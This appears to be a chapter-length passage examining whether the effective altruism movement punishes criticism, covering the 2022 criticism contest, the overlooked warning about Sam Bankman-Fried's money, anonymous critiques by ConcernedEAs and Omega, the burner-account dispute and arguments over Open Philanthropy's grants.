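We can't tell from this case how many people were afraid. Cremer wrote only of "some" readers and "many" private thanks. Her dozen messages came from people who had chosen to write to a critic, and such people are probably more likely than others to be worried. Several of the senior scholars may have been repeating one colleague's guess about Open Philanthropy. Gloor's call makes it more credible that the warnings happened, but he was checking the same few conversations.

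## The 2022 criticism contest and the warning about Sam Bankman-Fried's money

Three months after Cremer announced her paper, people in effective altruism launched the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which promised $100,000 in prizes for criticism. (Red teaming means looking for the strongest case against a plan, whatever one thinks of it.) The judges awarded $120,000. One entry that won nothing warned that the movement depended on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and was ignoring the conflicts of interest that came with his money. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

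People have since cited the contest both as proof that the movement welcomes criticism and as proof that it doesn't.

### A contest that FTX paid for

*Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) set out the rules on 1 June 2022. Lizka Vaintrob looked after content at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Fin Moorhouse was a researcher at Cremer's institute in Oxford, and Joshua Monrad worked at Effective Giving. CEA helped organise the contest. The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Bankman-Fried's company.

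The organisers thought there was too little good criticism. They quoted a speech in which William MacAskill said it would be "very bad indeed" if people had to believe certain things to get funding. Winners would receive $20,000, $5,000 or $1,000. The organisers were prepared to pay another $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course significantly, but nobody won that prize.

Critics could enter under an anonymous account or send their work privately. The judges included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff and several people from CEA, but no judge could veto a winner, and judges with a conflict of interest were supposed to stand aside. Aaron Gertler, who had argued in a comment on Cremer's post that fears of losing funding were unfounded, later joined the panel.

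The organisers also cautioned entrants against criticising the actions or motives of a specific individual, "especially without first asking them". They referred anyone with a complaint unsuitable for publication to CEA's community health team. The rule was sensible for a contest with cash prizes, which could otherwise reward character attacks. But it would also have applied to anyone asking how a donor had made his fortune, because that question concerned one man's conduct.

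A user called QixiSail asked how the organisers would protect critics from backlash. QixiSail wrote that people with long experience of the movement would have valuable things to say but would struggle to say them anonymously. QixiSail added that criticism would probably damage relationships, even if everyone meant well, because so many decisions in EA are made through personal networks. Moorhouse answered that the best plan would depend on the case and invited anyone who was worried to email the organisers. The reply was friendly, but it offered critics little protection from contacts who might quietly stop recommending them for jobs.

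The contest drew 341 entries. The judges disqualified about 45, mostly because they were too old. They treated about 60 as finalists and gave prizes to 31. The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two posts, one of which rebuilt and criticised the model that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses to compare charities. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of a well-known forecast of when very advanced AI might arrive. Lukas Gloor, who had checked Cremer's story by phone, won the same amount for a new approach to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist.

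The seven runners-up included a critique of Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform, an unflattering review of CEA's own projects, and the physicist Michael Nielsen's doubts about effective altruism as a whole. Another 20 entries received honourable mentions, including one that attacked the contest itself.

### The entry about Bankman-Fried

"The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest", published on the blogging site Medium under the name Sven Rone, argued that a community funded by very rich donors has a reason to adopt moral and political views that suit them, whether or not the arguments for those views are good. The main example was 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably while he was a major donor to the movement. The central worry was that his money might affect other people's judgement, which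 would have been a fair concern even if FTX had been honest.

In *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, ConcernedEAs (2023), an anonymous group of EA members, made this entry their main example of a warning the movement had failed to heed. They wrote that the entry's author had used a pen name for fear of harm to their career. This is plausible, since FTX money was then paying for a lot of jobs, but it is second-hand. The entry's own summary gives no reason for the pen name, and an EA Forum user who raised the matter just after FTX collapsed wrote only that the author had "likely" feared for their career.

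ConcernedEAs also described a related comment that gave good reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried. They said forum users downvoted it heavily and its author eventually deleted it. That person had actually written two comments. The first, posted under the contest results, asked whether any of Bankman-Fried's wealth came from fees on scams, money laundering and drug sales, and offered an apology if there was an innocent explanation. It stayed up, although one reader remembered its score being around zero before FTX collapsed.

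The second comment was harsher. The commenter pointed out that Binance, an early investor in FTX, had processed billions of dollars from hacks, frauds and illegal drug sales, according to a Reuters investigation. The commenter also asked why FTX was trying to buy other crypto firms with records of fraud, then deleted the comment and later reposted the text, explaining that it had "got downvoted a lot" and that the deletion had been "a bit of cowardice, I suppose".

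Another user who could still see the deleted comment reported a score of plus six, with a few votes of disagreement and probably no more than one or two downvotes. Some of the upvotes may have come after the collapse, so nobody can be sure what score the author saw before deleting it. The author admitted deleting the comment, but "downvoted heavily" probably overstates what happened. If a couple of downvotes were enough to prompt the deletion, that is a little worrying, because the author had checked the facts and thought the matter important.

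### Whether deep criticism is the unwelcome kind

ConcernedEAs argued that the movement tolerates "shallow" criticism more readily than "deep" criticism. They called a criticism shallow if it uses the movement's own vocabulary to propose a technical adjustment to something everyone already accepts, such as rating a charity programme 12 percent higher. A deep criticism implies that something fundamental is wrong and that people may have spent years on a mistake. It may also target powerful figures, start from different politics or sound like an outsider's.

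They thought EA was very open to shallow criticism, which they said they loved, but remarkably resistant to deep criticism. They reported that critics learn to disguise objections as naive questions and pad them with reassurances to avoid being called emotional or overconfident. They thought contests were valuable but best suited to "highly specific shallow critiques", and warned against treating a contest as proof that the movement was dealing with its problems.

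Scott Alexander had already rejected this kind of theory in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), written while the contest was still open. He thought effective altruists liked criticism too much, and noted that a typical careful post by a community leader got 25 to 50 upvotes while an attack on a popular approach to development aid got 389. He predicted that somebody would soon complain that the movement accepted only mild criticism and shut out anything threatening, and he thought that complaint was closer to "the exact opposite of the truth."

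Alexander drew his argument from his own profession, psychiatry. The American Psychiatric Association's 2019 annual meeting held many sessions on racism, bias and hierarchy in the field. He expected that a psychiatrist there would agree enthusiastically if told that the whole profession was systemically racist, but might get angry if asked why they prescribed s-ketamine, a variant of ketamine, for depression instead of ordinary ketamine. The claim about racism is not aimed at anyone in particular and requires no definite action, whereas the question about ketamine implies that this doctor is failing patients whom other doctors are treating better.

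Alexander then compared two criticisms of effective altruism. The first held that the movement was too individualistic and too fond of formal logic. The second, by Nuño Sempere, argued that Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants had been much less effective than the funder's other work and had continued after this was easy to see. Alexander could have predicted the first one's conclusions without reading it and could think of nobody who would lose status because of it, but he could name several people who stood to lose from the second. The replies to Sempere were polite, but Alexander got the impression that the essay had bothered people, because they argued about whether it was fair to specific people and quibbled over the arithmetic.

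This is a good argument, but Alexander's "sweeping" criticism is easy to attack because he chose a vague example. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had made a different sort of sweeping criticism. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Mowshowitz (2022) praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, then used their announcement to attack assumptions he thought the movement took for granted. He wrote in a reply, which Alexander published through the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), that the psychiatrists were only performing self-criticism. He said that anyone who seriously questioned psychiatry at that conference would get funny looks, and people would find a way to ignore them.

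If so, the audience is comfortable with sweeping criticism when it is a ritual, and may ignore other sweeping critics rather than attack them.

### Testing both theories against the prizes

The contest results count against a simple version of either theory. Some prizes went to criticism that was deep in ConcernedEAs' sense. Gloor tried to replace a basic framework that many effective altruists use, and won a top prize. Nielsen cautioned against new moral systems in general and coined the phrase "EA judo" for the habit of answering every valid criticism by saying it only strengthens the case for effective altruism. He won $5,000, and several judges started using the phrase. Tyler Alterman won the same amount for an account of becoming disillusioned with the movement. Mowshowitz received $1,000, although many judges disagreed with him.

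Specific criticism also did well, with eight of the 31 winning entries criticising a particular organisation's work. Three were about GiveWell, two about Open Philanthropy, one about CEA and one about Animal Charity Evaluators. The judges did not say whom the eighth was about. GiveWell's staff took the criticism very well. They agreed with one entry that their model overstated the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms, and said that making the change earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. They also opened their own criticism contest. Criticism of a named programme may not always hurt, or some organisations may be good at hiding that it does.

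The details give both theories some support. A judge who described themselves as left-leaning thought that ideological criticism was the weakest part of the field, partly because the movement's fiercest opponents had no reason to improve something they wanted to see disappear, and so hadn't entered. The same judge thought that one essay, on power and demographics in the movement, deserved at least $5,000. The essay, which proposed sharing out GiveWell's power to decide how much different benefits count, won nothing. That fits ConcernedEAs' account, though only one judge's opinion supports the claim that the essay deserved a prize.

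The reception of Sempere's essay fits Alexander's essay. The judges gave Sempere's $5,000 and praised it for taking on an extremely important target. They had some doubts about its estimates, and at least one judge also objected that when Sempere moved from what the grants achieved to why Open Philanthropy had made them, he seemed to insinuate more than the evidence supported.

Claire Zabel (2022), an Open Philanthropy employee, recommended Alexander's essay to EA Forum readers in a post of the same name, and quoted passages in which he presented Sempere's critique as a model. She was writing in a personal capacity and had not worked on the criminal justice programme. Still, an employee would probably not recommend such an essay publicly if the organisation punished all criticism.

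Jan Kulveit won an honourable mention for a list of ways money can make things worse. The judges thought funders should read it but complained that it relied on invented examples. Sven Rone's essay discussed some of the same problems using a real donor and a real organisation, and won nothing. The contrast is suggestive, but the essays differed in many other ways, and a judge could easily have preferred Kulveit's on merit.

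ConcernedEAs include criticism of powerful figures in their list of deep criticism, and Alexander tests whether criticism hurts by asking whether he can name the people who would lose status. Their terms differ, but on both accounts criticism becomes risky for the critic when it threatens identifiable people or their money, and how abstract it is matters much less. A philosopher can win a prize for rejecting utilitarianism, and a modeller can be thanked for correcting a spreadsheet. Critics have most to fear when they write that a particular donor's money is dubious, or that a particular grantmaker has been careless with it.

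The conflict-of-interest essay was therefore an odd choice to illustrate deep criticism. It asked the movement to identify, publicise and minimise its conflicts of interest, which is standard practice in medicine and journalism and challenges no moral theory. The essay was risky because of whom it named. Alexander could just as easily have used it as an example.

The mix of signed and anonymous winning entries fits this account only loosely, and the numbers are far too small to prove anything. Two of the three runners-up that criticised particular organisations came from anonymous accounts, while the other four runners-up were signed. But Sempere signed, and so did several honourable-mention winners who criticised GiveWell and Open Philanthropy.

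Jacobs (2025) argued in *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism* that the contest is weaker evidence of openness than it looks, once one considers who won and who lost. By one reader's count, only four of the 31 winners criticised effective altruism as a sceptical outsider would. That count seems rather strict, since it excludes Gloor's essay and every criticism of an organisation. But most of the winners were plainly trying to help the movement do its existing work better, as the organisers had asked. Like the Chinese government's consultations, the contest therefore doesn't show how people would have received criticism nobody had requested.

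### What a losing entry can prove

ConcernedEAs met a good deal of resistance in the replies. One commenter thought they had assumed that effective altruists dismissed anti-capitalist and post-colonial critiques out of closed-mindedness, when the critiques might simply be bad. This commenter wrote that a movement should be open to good criticism without wasting its time on the rest. Another found some of the left-wing criticism too hostile to engage with, and said that those who thought its arguments were sound should defend them directly instead of recommending general openness to them.

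Somebody then asked ConcernedEAs for at least one concrete example of a high-quality, deep critique that had not been given enough consideration. The request was fair, because the theory is nearly impossible to test without examples. A reader pointed to the Sven Rone essay. The questioner answered that the essay would have had more impact if it had spent less time on conflicts of interest in the abstract and said outright that crypto was bad. The reader thought the essay had said that outright.

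That leaves one strong example, which ConcernedEAs chose after FTX collapsed. The collapse made the essay look prophetic, but professional investors with their own money at stake had also missed what was wrong at FTX. The contest also received hundreds of other warnings, most of which people have forgotten because nothing dramatic followed.

About 90 percent of the roughly 296 eligible entries won nothing, including about half the finalists. Even if a biased panel would have been certain to reject an essay about Bankman-Fried, a fair panel would have rejected an entry of average quality nine times in ten, so a biased panel was only about 1.1 times as likely to reject it. If the essay was as good as a typical finalist, a biased panel was about twice as likely to reject it. The rejection is strong evidence of bias only for someone already convinced that the essay was one of the best in the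 contest.

When the results came out, one judge listed the entry warning about Sam Bankman-Fried's money among the losing entries that deserved more attention. The judge didn't accept all of its claims but said it described an important risk of taking so much money from so few sources. As far as the judge knew, nobody had yet posted it on the EA Forum, so forum readers may have had little chance to vote on it.

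The prize money created its own conflict of interest, because Bankman-Fried's fund was paying for a contest in which one entry criticised the movement's reliance on him. There is no sign that the fund interfered, but the judges came from a small community that it helped support, and they could have gone easy on the fund without realising it.

### Criticism that nobody submitted

People can still read an essay that lost the contest and decide whether the judges made a mistake. But criticism that people kept to themselves was never entered, so it doesn't appear in a list of winners and losers.

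Some earlier complaints about Bankman-Fried became public when FTX failed. On 11 November 2022, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer pay many of the grants they had promised. Within a day, Kerry Vaughan posted a long comment on it about Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried founded before FTX. Vaughan had friends who worked there in its first six months and then left as a group. By Vaughan's account, they had complained of reckless risks, poor controls on money and Bankman-Fried's failure to honour an agreement about who owned the company. Vaughan believed this was widely known among EA leaders.

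Vaughan was "reasonably afraid" that talking about it would make powerful enemies in the EA community, and so had not raised it sooner. This is self-censorship in the strict sense, on a subject that turned out to matter enormously. But it is Vaughan's own explanation, given after the disaster, and fear is a more flattering reason for silence than indifference. Vaughan's information was also second-hand.

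An anonymous former Alameda employee called Vaughan's summary inaccurate and denied that there had been any elaborate conspiracy. A user called nbouscal, who had also been at Alameda and whom Vaughan had quoted, thought the account of the ownership dispute was overstated but basically right. Vaughan had also written that most of those who left had signed non-disclosure agreements in exchange for severance pay. Two people who had signed replied that their agreements had no clause against criticising the company, and nbouscal, who had never signed one, conceded having probably misremembered.

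So contracts don't seem to explain why the former staff stayed quiet, but fear isn't the only other possible explanation. The anonymous employee assumed that former colleagues were silent by then because everyone connected with FTX was about to be in trouble. Nbouscal had avoided all news of Bankman-Fried for years because it was upsetting. Others may have thought that a quarrel at a start-up was nobody else's business. John Maxwell, another commenter, pointed out that many people had known worrying things about Bankman-Fried from his public interviews, and few had complained about those either.

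Meanwhile, people were publishing a lot of criticism. A commenter on *EA is probably undergoing evaporative cooling right now*, a post written after FTX collapsed, said the contest had caused a huge increase in criticism and that the collapse was followed by almost non-stop criticism, much of it highly upvoted. The commenter hardly felt there was a shortage, and was starting to worry that the movement was getting too distracted.

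## Anonymous critics in 2023 and who has least to lose

In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, about ten people writing anonymously as ConcernedEAs posted *Doing EA Better* (2023), a criticism of effective altruism that ran to more than 20,000 words. The group later republished part of it as the essay on shallow and deep criticism. *Doing EA Better* argued that the movement was too uniform and too hierarchical, that a few people made its decisions in private, and that some of its beliefs suited its donors suspiciously well.

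Readers responded to the post. One mentioned 400 comments, and the group reported emails from very prominent members who were willing to discuss concrete changes. The group's forum profile shows 413 karma for all its posts and comments combined, so the post's own score was probably lower.

### Why ten authors withheld their names

The contributors wrote that they were "anonymous for a reason". They believed many members agreed with much of the post but kept quiet because speaking up would endanger their careers, access to EA events and chances of ever getting another grant. Most contributors worked on existential risk, and most either had precarious, grant-funded jobs or were living on savings while they applied for funding, so they had about as much to lose as anyone in the field. A couple may have had less to lose, since *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* counts them among the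 critics who had left the movement or been pushed out.

They thought that prominent grantmakers sincerely wanted frank applications, but that applicants had reasons to doubt it. Few deep critics seemed to get grants, and the grantmakers seemed to have similar backgrounds and opinions. The authors also said they had repeatedly seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the scientists were not "value-aligned". That term is supposed to mean sharing the movement's goals, but in their experience it usually meant accepting a whole package of views. Since the funders all knew each other, a heretical remark in one application might ruin an applicant's chances with all of them.

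This is an argument from circumstances. The anonymous critics offered doubters as much detail as anonymity allowed, but described no contributor who had lost a grant over a criticism. One of their main examples was what happened to Cremer and Kemp, and Cremer had said she didn't know whether the warnings about funders were justified.

The critics' account of how their group formed is better evidence of silence. Each contributor had reached most of the criticisms alone, then learned in private conversation that others agreed. This would happen if people were hiding their opinions from each other, but also if they were merely busy or shy.

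### Omega's reviews of two laboratories

In spring 2023, an account called Omega started reviewing AI safety laboratories. Its two main authors were a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person who knew the EA community. They chose large, well-funded organisations that had received little outside evaluation. They said that much of the criticism of these organisations was shared in private, where junior people never heard it, so newcomers were choosing employers by their fame.

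The first review, in March, covered Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that had received just over $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Omega thought Redwood's research was underwhelming for the money and that it had too few experienced machine-learning researchers. Omega also reported burnout and abrupt dismissals. The most delicate part concerned Redwood's ties to its main funder. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked from an office Redwood ran. Omega suggested that these ties might partly explain why such a young organisation had received so much.

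Redwood had seen a draft and sent corrections. Its chief executive, Nate Thomas, replied in public, thanked the authors and agreed that the laboratory was producing too little research. He said it had grown too fast, against the advice of people at Open Philanthropy, and that he felt bad about what this had done to some staff. He disagreed about which of its projects mattered most, and denied that his team had neglected to read the earlier literature before starting a project that failed. One reader admired how humble the reply was, and another noticed that he hadn't mentioned the conflicts of interest with the funder.

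Omega's second review in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) was harsher. It covered Conjecture, a London start-up that had raised about $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists. Omega called Conjecture's research low-quality, advised most people to work elsewhere, and accused its chief executive of misrepresenting the company to outsiders. Omega gave few details of the last accusation because its sources had asked for confidentiality.

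Conjecture's leaders called the draft "a hit piece" and refused to answer it point by point. They said it used outdated information selectively, and that they couldn't respond to private conversations whose details the authors had obscured. They also suspected that a disagreement about strategy had turned into an attack on their reputation, because Conjecture had criticised EA funders for supporting companies racing to build superintelligence. Omega softened the tone and corrected some passages, but replied that many people in the field shared Conjecture's worries about those companies and that these worries had played no part in the review.

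The authors wrote in their introduction to the series that signing their names would be professionally unwise. They told a commenter that they were giving up any credit for the work to protect themselves from retaliation. They also noticed a smaller chilling effect around Conjecture itself, which was the legal and financial host for two AI safety training programmes. They thought people who hoped to join those programmes might be reluctant to criticise it.

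The critics drew hostile comments despite being anonymous. *Omega's shortform* contains reflections by the non-technical author, who had given up many weekends to work on the post and took the comments hard. The author thought readers might have been gentler with people whose names they knew. Several readers sent encouragement. Oliver Habryka disagreed strongly with both reviews but offered to help with future ones because he wanted more people to examine the field's organisations. He had been considering a post about his own substantial concerns about Conjecture.

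Omega had promised further reviews of Anthropic and of Open Philanthropy itself, but a reader later wrote that they were sorry the series had not continued. Omega had criticised one of Open Philanthropy's grantees and a company funded mainly by other sources, but apparently never published the review of Open Philanthropy. Fear may have stopped Omega, but exhaustion after the reception of the Conjecture review would explain it just as well.

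### The people who know most and the people who speak

In early 2023, Ozzie Gooen posted an essay on the EA Forum about which groups in and around effective altruism were uncomfortable criticising which others. He had worked in grantmaking, knew many of the funders personally, and was trying to improve how people evaluate projects aimed at the long-term future. He admitted he relied mostly on anecdotes and introspection.

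Gooen thought people found it fairly easy to criticise global health charities. When GiveWell started, its staff were not friends with the people who ran the charities they assessed. In work on the long-term future, including AI safety, potential evaluators go to the same conferences as the people they would evaluate. People debated AI safety strategies and research directions candidly, but rarely evaluated organisations in public.

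People seemed most nervous about funders. There were only a few, their opinions seemed closely correlated, and someone who didn't know them well could feel that upsetting one meant a lifetime ban from nearly every senior position in the movement. Gooen respected most of them, but they still made him very nervous. He also pointed out that funders find it awkward to answer bad criticism publicly, because they look like bullies, but can act on their resentment in private. A critic who hears nothing back therefore can't tell whether the funder will hold the criticism against them when they next apply.

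He concluded that the people who could give the best criticism generally stay quiet. Outspoken critics more often have less to lose, and for the same reason they tend to know less. Recent complaints about the movement's leaders seemed to come mostly from newcomers, people on its fringes or anonymous accounts.

If this is right, readers who judge by visible dissent will misjudge how good the criticism is as well as how much of it exists. Someone who has worked closely with a grantmaker knows which decisions were careless, but probably also needs that grantmaker's goodwill. People with no connection to the grantmaker can write freely, but they may have to guess which decisions those were. Readers then see a lot of mediocre criticism and may conclude that there isn't any better. Gooen wrote that he knew several smart people who had made novel arguments against EA ideas to him in person but were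 reluctant to post them.

The philosopher Michael Plant added in a comment that people who feel free to criticise, and see others doing it, infer that everyone feels the same and that everything important gets said. He thought this was particularly likely among the powerful. Funders whose colleagues mostly agree with them will hear some honest disagreement at work, and may not realise that people with deeper objections are saying nothing. Plant had spoken to many people who doubted longtermism but had decided, rationally in his view, that it would not be smart to say so. He had often criticised other parts of the movement himself and still found it stressful.

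A software engineer who had moved to Berkeley to work on LessWrong kept hearing that people were afraid to annoy funders, and was surprised every time. The engineer argued that critics should publish and accept any consequences, but acknowledged that this was easy to say for someone whose worst realistic outcome was returning to an ordinary software job, with no hurry to find one, and that many others in the field had no such alternative.

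There is also good evidence on the other side. David Thorstad, a philosopher who wrote a blog called Ineffective Altruism, replied to Gooen that effective altruists kept inviting him to speak at their conferences because of the blog. He said they read his criticisms to the end and preferred the dense, rigorous ones. He had found them more open to critics than many other communities he belonged to, including highly educated ones. He had sometimes been frightened and couldn't promise that he would never face a penalty, but he wanted to credit them for their openness. He declined to speak for critics who raised other kinds of objection or wrote from other positions. His experience is strong evidence that the movement doesn't punish intellectual opposition as such, but weaker evidence about how it treats a grantee who complains about a grant.

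Another commenter thought Gooen had missed a different problem, that people in AI safety barely engaged with criticism at all. For example, they said, a well-qualified researcher had written some critical posts about deceptive alignment, the idea that an AI system might pretend to share its developers' goals, and had received only one or two thoughtful replies. Matthew Dahlhausen had made a similar complaint in reply to Gaensbauer.

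A few well-known criticisms show how authors can differ in what they stand to lose:

| Criticism | Authors' position | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| *Doing EA Better* | Mostly living on grants or looking for them | No |
| Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* | One author at an institute partly funded by Open Philanthropy | Yes |
| Omega's reviews | At least one AI safety researcher; employers unknown | No |
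| Lewars's essay on Coefficient Giving | Adviser to large donors | Yes |

These four are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how common any pattern is. Cremer fits Gooen's theory poorly, because she was an insider with something to lose and still signed her criticism.

### The dispute over burner accounts

By February 2023, people were complaining about anonymous accounts. One forum user spent about five minutes skimming a few days of posts and listed ten new anonymous accounts. Many were burner accounts, created for a post or two so that nobody could connect the criticism with the writer's usual name.

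In *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, Quinn (2023) called burner accounts a sign that the community was failing at something. If the people using them were responding sensibly to their surroundings, Quinn argued, the surroundings needed fixing. But Quinn also thought that some of the anonymous comments were cowardly, and admitted to feeling like a coward when holding back for the sake of reputation.

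Some replies treated anonymity as a sensible response to danger. One person, posting from a burner account, said an influential member of the movement had explicitly refused to support their project because of their opinions. They had never learned which opinions were unacceptable, but inferred that the problem was their public criticism of senior people, since nobody had objected to anything else. They said they would have been more willing to sign their name if senior staff had responded to such stories by looking for more of them, instead of asking each other whether they had ever retaliated and accepting the answer.

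Another commenter pointed to an abandoned proposal to score people who attended EA conferences. According to an article the commenter cited, the scheme would have given low marks to people working on global poverty or climate change and high marks to those working on AI or at EA organisations. The commenter thought people who had heard about this could reasonably wonder whether anyone was also tracking their forum posts.

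Other people suspected a cascade, in which a few critics report that criticizing has hurt them, so others post anonymously. Their anonymity makes the danger look real, which leads still more people to do the same. The commenter who proposed this could believe that retaliation had happened at some point but would be very surprised if it was widespread, especially because much of the anonymous criticism was so mild.

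A second commenter added that "I'm afraid of professional retaliation" is a respectable reason to hide, whereas fear of funny looks sounds cowardly. People with either fear therefore have a reason to cite retaliation, so more people will cite it than fear it. This commenter thought that EA institutions did punish people for not conforming, about as much as other white-collar employers do. But in every case the commenter knew of, the cause was more serious than a forum post, such as giving material support to an institution that others disliked, or an ordinary power struggle.

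The cascade theory is plausible, and *Doing EA Better* fits part of it, since it cites Cremer's warnings as a reason for caution. The theory would explain how fear could spread without any new cases, but it doesn't show that there were none. The best-documented case came from a writer whose sceptical essay about longtermism later entered the EA Handbook. This writer had thought such fears were mostly social anxiety, until a longtermist organisation rejected their job application and gave that scepticism as the reason. The writer thought the decision perfectly fair and was grateful for the explanation, but concluded that the anxious people had been more correct than they had seemed. An organisation may reasonably want staff who believe in its mission, but an applicant who foresees this has a financial reason to keep such doubts private.

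Several people offered reassurance. Someone at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said it did not consider applicants' forum history when hiring and employed several of the forum's highest-karma users. Another person had criticised about a dozen EA organisations and guessed that it had helped them overall. A third had benefited from posting controversial opinions under their own name, but faced the objection that they were very close to the leadership and usually defended its views against the rank and file.

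Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, argued that people wanting to hide was not strong evidence that they needed to. One reader put this in terms of probability, saying there would be about as many burner accounts whether or not hiding was important. Plant found the remark dismissive and called leaders' promises not to punish critics "cheap talk". Somebody reminded him that GiveWell had liked his criticism enough to give him tens of thousands of dollars and start a contest to attract more criticism. Plant answered that he had been thinking of people in general, and that prizes could reduce fear without removing it. Another user thought the exchange had confused technical criticism, such as Plant's of GiveWell, with questioning a conflict of interest or someone's power, which is socially risky.

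ConcernedEAs said in the thread that they would probably stay anonymous until someone sent "costly signals" that deep criticism was safe. They wanted people with much more varied opinions to make grant and hiring decisions. A user called Robi instead proposed an experiment, which was to write a real grant application, ask grantmakers how much they would give, publish a harsh attack on the funder, and then apply. When someone pointed out that the grantmakers could now read about the plan, Robi replied, "I guess I should've posted the above comment from a burner account".

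In a less good-humoured exchange, one critic of ConcernedEAs suggested, with only 25 percent confidence, that wanting to be anonymous was a sign of not belonging in the movement. Asked whether they would be less likely to hire the ten authors if the authors had signed their names, the critic answered, "Plausibly, but who knows." The critic wasn't running an organisation and thought the authors would still be suitable for most projects, but the answer was unlikely to persuade the ten to reveal their names.

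### What anonymity lets out and what it can't

If *Doing EA Better* and Omega's reviews count as proof of open debate, they also count as evidence of fear, because their writers said they expected a penalty. Using pseudonyms did let them publish some criticism that might otherwise have stayed private.

A burner account doesn't necessarily indicate much fear, though. One commenter on Quinn's post observed that most people gain little by signing a controversial post, so even a small chance of damage to their career makes anonymity the better choice. Anonymity is stronger evidence of fear when authors give up something valuable for it, as Omega's did when they took no credit for months of work on evenings and weekends.

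The penalty people expect may not come from a funder either. One person switched to a burner account after a scandal over an old email of Nick Bostrom's because they were afraid of journalists and search engines, but they were happy to voice the same opinions at a local EA group. Others had jobs outside the movement where any online controversy could hurt them. Anyone who counts burner accounts to measure fear of Open Philanthropy will include all these people.

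Anonymous critics also lose credibility. A reader of the Conjecture review complained that he couldn't judge a claim about unnamed officials, made by unnamed authors on the word of unnamed sources. *Against anonymous hit pieces* objected to Omega's reviews on similar grounds and proposed that a small panel of trusted people check the credentials and interests of anonymous critics. Its author posted it from a burner account. A commenter pointed this out and took it as a sign that the fear ran deeper than expected, but the author saw no inconsistency and offered to undergo the same checks. Such a panel could also tell readers whether a critic depended on the funder in question.

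A panel can't help people whose information would identify them. When Conjecture's leaders read Omega's draft, they thought some of it came from a private channel they had shared with about 15 grant recommenders and the FTX Future Fund's team. They concluded that someone had leaked the material or that one of the authors had been involved in the grantmaking. Omega answered that more than 90 percent of the review came from public information and the authors' own impressions, but removed a reference to one conversation and the details of Conjecture's growth plans.

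Omega's authors also often had to leave out things they had seen themselves, because including them might reveal who they were. Anonymous critics can safely write about published research, public grants or the movement's general culture. But if a grantmaker says something improper to one applicant on a call, the applicant can't describe it anonymously, because the grantmaker will know who wrote the post.

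## The public quarrel with Open Philanthropy and its main donor

Omega never published its promised review of Open Philanthropy, but in 2023 another EA Forum user invited everyone to criticise the funder. This user wrote that Moskovitz had recently described the forum as a kind of appeals board for Open Philanthropy's conflicts of interest, but that hardly anyone there seemed to make specific complaints about the funder.

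The user first complained about funding for technical alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. The user said that the organisations that had received substantial funding for it in the previous two years were all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed "almost necessary" to get money. The user suggested giving more people the power to make grants and having Open Philanthropy publish the share of its money that went to organisations whose leaders had been in intimate relationships with its grantmakers.

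The post scored 85 points but drew only eight comments, and none described a lost grant or a warning to keep quiet. One commenter listed the funder's public grants of $1 million or more for technical safety work in 2021 and 2022. Redwood had received the most, but another $14.4 million had gone to professors at many universities. The commenter also doubted that a strict rule against personal connections would work. People who care about AI safety move to Berkeley, where they share offices, parties and friends, so under such a rule many grantmakers couldn't date anyone in their social circle. Another commenter pointed out that people who work on alignment would tend both to get alignment grants and to meet alignment grantmakers, even if friendship never influenced a decision.

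The open invitation drew only eight comments, and it's hard to say why. Perhaps few people had a complaint. Anyone who did would have had to sign a statement like "they turned me down because I don't know the right people", which is embarrassing even if nobody retaliates, because most readers will suspect that the application was weak.

### A grant to Helena

Earlier in 2023, someone asked on the forum why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to an organisation called Helena for work on health security policy. The writer could find no record of Helena doing such work and thought it looked like its founder's vanity project. They used a semi-anonymous account, partly for convenience and partly because they would keep working in the same field as the funder. They also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had once turned them down for a job and had previously funded their employer.

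The Open Philanthropy employee who had investigated the grant replied that he had checked Helena's claims with other people, considered similar worries, and decided that the grant was worth making as a bet with a small chance of a large payoff. One reader called this answer "very close to content-free". Moskovitz then remarked that no other foundation had forums devoted to tearing its grants apart. When somebody asked whether he thought the criticism added any value, he apologised for being snarky and said he was 80 percent confident that it did. His point was that people often say nobody scrutinises Open Philanthropy "while engaging in an explicit act of scrutiny".

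He was right about that thread, where a stranger had found the grant in a public database and criticised it at length, and both the responsible employee and the donor had answered. But a commenter who had defended the funder's reticence then reported a private message from someone who didn't feel comfortable criticising Open Philanthropy in public. The sender's criticism was very mild, asking only whether a foundation that had decided years earlier that openness wasn't very important should still call itself "Open". One person's reluctance doesn't prove much, but it shows that scrutiny and self-censorship can occur in the same thread.

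The original critic may also have been wrong about Helena. Six months later, an observer with no connection to the grant returned to say that Helena's recent work had basically justified it. A funder who has to defend such grants in public before anyone can know how they will turn out has an understandable reason to find these threads tiresome.

### The cuts of June 2024

The largest public argument began on 14 June 2024, when Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, published *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024). He announced that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and would by default stop expanding into new ones. He apologised to the affected grantees and acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

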